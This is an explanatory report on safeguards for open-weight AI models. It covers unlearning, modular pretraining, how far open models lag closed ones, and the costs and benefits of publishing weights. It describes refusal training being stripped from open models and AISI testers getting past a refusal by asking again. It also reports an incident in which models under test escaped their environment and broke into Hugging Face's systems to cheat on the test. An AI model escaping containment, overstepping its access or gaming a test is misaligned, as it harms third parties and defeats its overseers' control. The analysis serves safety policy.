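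Such software can keep improving after a developer has published a model. *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) describes 72 runs in which a strong model wrote supporting software for a weaker one. With that software, the weaker model came closer to the performance of much stronger models on puzzles about what other people believe. The gains shrank as the weaker model got better, and the hardest puzzles stayed hard. But an open-weight model that looked safe at release could become more useful to an attacker whenever somebody releases a better model that can write tools for it.

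A developer may also find that its model has a skill it never set out to teach. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it described a test on adeno-associated viruses, which carry gene therapies into cells. The models had to predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of the virus's outer shell. Anthropic had not explicitly trained them for this, but they beat specialised protein models. The virus designs were unpublished, so the models are unlikely to have memorised the answers.

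The models had presumably read a great deal of biology, and Anthropic says shell assembly is the simplest trait to predict in this setting, so this is weaker evidence than it may seem that a skill can appear without relevant training. It still shows why it is hard to list forbidden skills in advance. Anthropic had previously blocked a narrow set of questions about biological weapons but was no longer certain that this was enough.

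A model has no parts list that shows everything it can do, but developers can partly make up for this by trying hard to draw out its abilities, as OpenAI did when it retrained gpt-oss to be as dangerous as possible. The flat results on some of AISI's tests also suggest that extra effort does not raise every ability. Still, a developer can't test a model with tools that nobody has built yet, so test results show only the minimum the model can do, whereas an HD 6950 could be unlocked to at most 1,536 shaders.

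### Skills that share the same weights

Each group of shaders on a graphics chip is a separate block, so AMD could switch some off without harming the others. A model has no such block for virology or hacking, because each skill depends on many weights that also contribute to other skills. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) says that unlearning fails after a few steps of hostile fine-tuning, and that models are not organised in a way that makes it easy to remove individual skills.

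A model's tendency to give harmful answers may be easier to remove than the knowledge behind them. According to *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026), deleting about one weight in 100,000, or fewer, made models much less harmful under strong jailbreaks and left most of their general ability intact. Factual knowledge could not be separated in this way. The deletion also made the models refuse harmless questions about financial advice more often.

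In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) tried to confine hazardous knowledge to a separate part of the model. They used mixture-of-experts models, which contain many small networks called experts and send each token to only a few of them. They added eight experts to each layer and trained only those on hazardous text, while training the original experts on ordinary text. They then deleted the new experts and applied a light form of unlearning to the remaining model.

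On one version of the Chinese model Qwen, the score on WMDP-Bio fell from 83.2 to 32.4 percent, not far above the 25 percent expected from guessing. The score on a test of general knowledge fell from 82.4 to 77.2 percent. Across the three models in the study, most of the loss on the general test was in ten biology and health subjects, which make up 15 percent of the questions. So a developer that removes hazardous biology this way also removes some medical knowledge. The damage can also extend to less related subjects, as when removing cybersecurity knowledge from Google's Gemma 4 cut its score on school mathematics problems from 71.4 to 53.6 percent, although more ordinary training brought it back to 69.9.

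Some of the hazardous knowledge also came back when the team trained the models further on 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions, with the life-science material removed. With a standard unlearning method, Qwen's score rebounded from 44.1 to 78.3 percent, while with the new method it rose only from 32.4 to 42.8 percent. On another model, Intern-S2, the new method lost almost half of its effect. A model can regain any fraction of a skill, whereas a re-enabled shader either works or is faulty.

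These results offer limited reassurance about open weights, because Jin and colleagues put the removable experts back before the extra training. They did this so that the experts could absorb any hazardous knowledge, then deleted them again at the end. Someone who downloads the public file doesn't have those experts and would train the remaining weights. The comparison can therefore help developers prepare a model for release, but it doesn't show how well the released model would resist tampering.

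A developer might do better by isolating the knowledge during training. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on Wikipedia so that biology articles changed only a designated part of the weights, then erased that part. Restoring the biology knowledge took 92 million tokens of retraining, compared with 13 million after ordinary unlearning. The method made training on everything else about 6 percent less efficient.

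In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) extended the idea to several subjects by giving a model removable modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. Each module can be on or off, so one training run produces 16 versions of the model. Deleting a module worked about as well as never training on the subject, in models with between 50 million and 5 billion weights. A developer could publish the model file without the sensitive modules.

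If this worked on the largest models, it would remove much of the difference between a model and a chip, but that is a long way off. The attackers in the study had only about half a million tokens to retrain with, roughly one six-hundredth of what the longest attacks in *Deep Ignorance* used. Roland and colleagues expect a better-equipped attacker to recover part of the skill. They also measured how well the models predicted text, not whether they could do real tasks. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, a summary of the same research, says that the company has not used the method in any of its production models and may never do so, and that some skills may be too closely tied to general knowledge for any method to separate. Hacking is a likely example because it draws heavily on ordinary programming.

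### One altered file is enough

Each owner of an HD 6950 had to flash their own card to unlock it, whereas if one person alters a model, everyone else can download the result. *The ATOM Report* (2026) counts more than 3 billion downloads of about 1,500 open models between November 2023 and March 2026. One person can account for many of those downloads, and the total doesn't show how many of the files had lost their safeguards.

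Copying changes how good a safeguard has to be. Suppose that 5,000 people try to remove one, that each has a 0.1 percent chance, and that the attempts are independent, meaning that one person's result says nothing about another's. Each person fails with a probability of 0.999, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.999^5000 ≈ 0.993

or about 99.3 percent. On average, five people succeed. If they were unlocking HD 6950s, AMD would lose at most $350 in sales. If they were altering a model, any one of the five could supply the whole world.

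Treating attempts as independent is a strong assumption, and it suits models less well than cards. Graphics chips differ, so the same firmware could work on one HD 6950 and fail on the next. Because all copies of a model are identical, a published method that fails for one person will probably fail for everyone who uses it in the same way, and a thousand more attempts add little chance of success. In the table, each person's chance stays at 0.1 percent on average, and only the relationship between attempts changes.

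| Assumption about the 5,000 attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| All independent | 99.3% |
| 50 independent methods, each used by 100 people with the same result | 4.9% |
| An even chance that nobody can break the safeguard; otherwise 0.2% per person, independently | 50% |
| Everybody uses one method and gets the same result | 0.1% |

So the 99.3 percent figure is an illustration rather than a forecast. Real attackers also learn from each other's failures, which could push the chance back up. And some safeguards do fail at random. When DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, AISI's testers got past the refusal by asking a few more times. The calculation is hardly needed for refusal training in open-weight models, because outside testers have removed that training from almost every model they tried.

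A copied file still needs a computer to run on. At half a byte per weight, Kimi K3.1 Pro would take up 1.4 terabytes, far more than any home graphics card can hold. This keeps out some casual users, but others can rent the hardware or pay somebody who has it to run the model.

How much it matters that one person removes a restriction depends on the harm that could follow. A card maker can ignore a few hobbyists because its losses grow with the number of unlocked cards. Some misuse of AI is similar. The total damage from fraudulent emails depends on how many people send them, so a safeguard that stops nine fraudsters in ten is well worth having. But a single use of AI to help make a biological weapon could be a catastrophe. A developer worried about that has to consider whether the most capable person who might want to remove the safeguard could do it, even if most people would fail.

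### Fixing the next batch

Nvidia could tighten its mining limit on new cards but not on those it had already sold, so hardware makers can't really take back their mistakes either. But a batch of unlockable cards is fixed in number, and corrected cards soon outnumber it. The first release of an open-weight model, by contrast, can be copied for everyone who will ever want it, and nobody has to switch if the developer publishes a safer version.

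According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a developer who publishes a model's weights gives up the ability to detect misuse, improve safeguards as weaknesses appear, control who has access, and withdraw the model. The loss is permanent, because people can keep copies on private systems that nobody monitors.

Old models fall behind newer ones, and the world can adapt to them. This is fairly reassuring about hacking, since software companies can fix the flaws that today's models can exploit. It is less reassuring about biology, where new defences may take years to develop.

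Users also benefit from permanence. AISI points out that the supplier of an open-weight model can't change or discontinue it once someone has a copy. Fable's customers had no such protection, and in June they lost access to the model for nearly three weeks because of a government letter.

*Unbundling AI Openness* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2026) objects to the idea that a model is either open or closed. A developer can make separate decisions about its data, source code, weights, system prompts (standing instructions to the model) and operating records. That gives it more choice than AMD had, and some of the options carry little risk that someone will remove the model's restrictions. For instance, it could show outsiders its operating records and keep the weights private. But the weights are what an attacker needs, so once they are public, withholding the rest offers little protection.

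### When another model catches up

Buyers could get 1,536 shaders without unlocking an HD 6950, because AMD sold them in the HD 6970 for $70 more. But the public can't buy Mythos, so people who want its abilities could try to bypass Fable's safeguards or wait until someone publishes an equally good model.

The wait for a comparable open model may be short. AISI compared two open models with older closed ones, using 70 short hacking tasks and several simulated networks. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 from February. On the longer network attacks, it matched Claude Opus 4.5 from November 2025. AISI put the lag at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. It considers the network results weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than tasks.

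Other estimates cover general ability. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many tests into one index. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted the days since a public closed model first reached an open model's score. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 tests, including eight whose questions are not public.

| Source | Comparison | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|
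| AISI | Hacking, 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | General ability, since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, general ability | 64 days when its weights came out; 93 days by 3 December |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public tests | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private tests | 8 to 10 months |

The difference between the last two rows suggests that the tests partly explain the short lags. Developers can tune a model to do well on public questions, deliberately or not. Clark, in *Import AI 465*, suspected this of Kimi K3, though as a co-founder of Anthropic he works for a competitor. The lag can also be longer on the hardest work, such as the browser attacks, where K3 fell far behind the best closed models. All these estimates start from a closed model's public release, so they exclude any time its developer had it privately.

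AISI warned that it could not predict from its figures whether open models would match the large jump in hacking ability that came with Claude Mythos Preview in April. By October, GLM-5.3 had nearly matched Mythos Preview on Anthropic's browser test. One test isn't conclusive, but the result makes it harder to rely on a lag of much more than half a year.

When an open model catches up with a hosted one, the dangerous ability that the hosted model's safeguard blocks becomes available without the safeguard. The safeguard therefore has a limited useful life, even if nobody breaks it. Nvidia's mining limit also had a limited useful life, but in that case the deadline helped Nvidia.

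### What a few months are worth

A delay can still be valuable if defenders use it. AISI describes the lag as preparation time, when network defenders can use the best closed models before attackers have something similar. There are signs that defenders are doing this. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that the Linux kernel's developers disclosed 442 security flaws in three days in July. AI tools probably found many of them, though nobody had confirmed it.

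Finding a flaw doesn't protect users until they install the fix. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October experiment in which GLM-5.3 used Firefox fixes that were public but had not yet reached users to build working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. The months of preparation help much less if users are slow to update, and in this case even those who update promptly would have been exposed for a while.

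Added cost helps in a similar way, as long as attackers can't share it. Every attacker who needs a large server has to pay to rent one, but only the first to remove a refusal has to pay for removing it. Using an open model can also be cheap. AISI estimated that one long attempt on a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model didn't get as far.

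Low prices are another argument for publishing weights. People can also adapt an open model to their own work and run it without sending data to anyone, and some safety research requires the weights. Nobel and colleagues cite a Boston hospital where Meta's open Llama 3.1 matched leading closed models at suggesting diagnoses for difficult cases. Open models are attractive to hospitals because they have to protect patients' records. Nobel and colleagues also mention WormGPT, which somebody built on another open model to write malware and fraudulent emails. Clark expects powerful open models to bring a boom in new businesses. Clark also expects problems that nobody has foreseen, because most AI policy assumes that a few companies control the best systems.

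Defenders sometimes need an open model because it has fewer safeguards. In July, OpenAI was testing models with their safeguards off when the models escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems to cheat on the test. According to Uren, Hugging Face first tried to analyse the break-in with leading hosted models, but their safeguards interfered because the evidence was full of real attack commands and the providers couldn't tell an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines and analysed more than 17,000 recorded actions in hours, a job that would usually have taken days.

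Vetted access of the kind Anthropic now offers could have solved this problem only if Hugging Face had applied before the attack. An organisation that has just been hacked can't wait for approval, and it may not want to send its stolen passwords to another company. Uren concludes that the US government should not ban foreign open-weight models outright. He expects the US and Chinese governments to restrict them anyway, for different reasons. American officials accuse Chinese companies of stealing US technology through distillation. Uren thinks the Chinese government will be uneasy about publishing models that may soon be able to carry out an attack like the one on Hugging Face.
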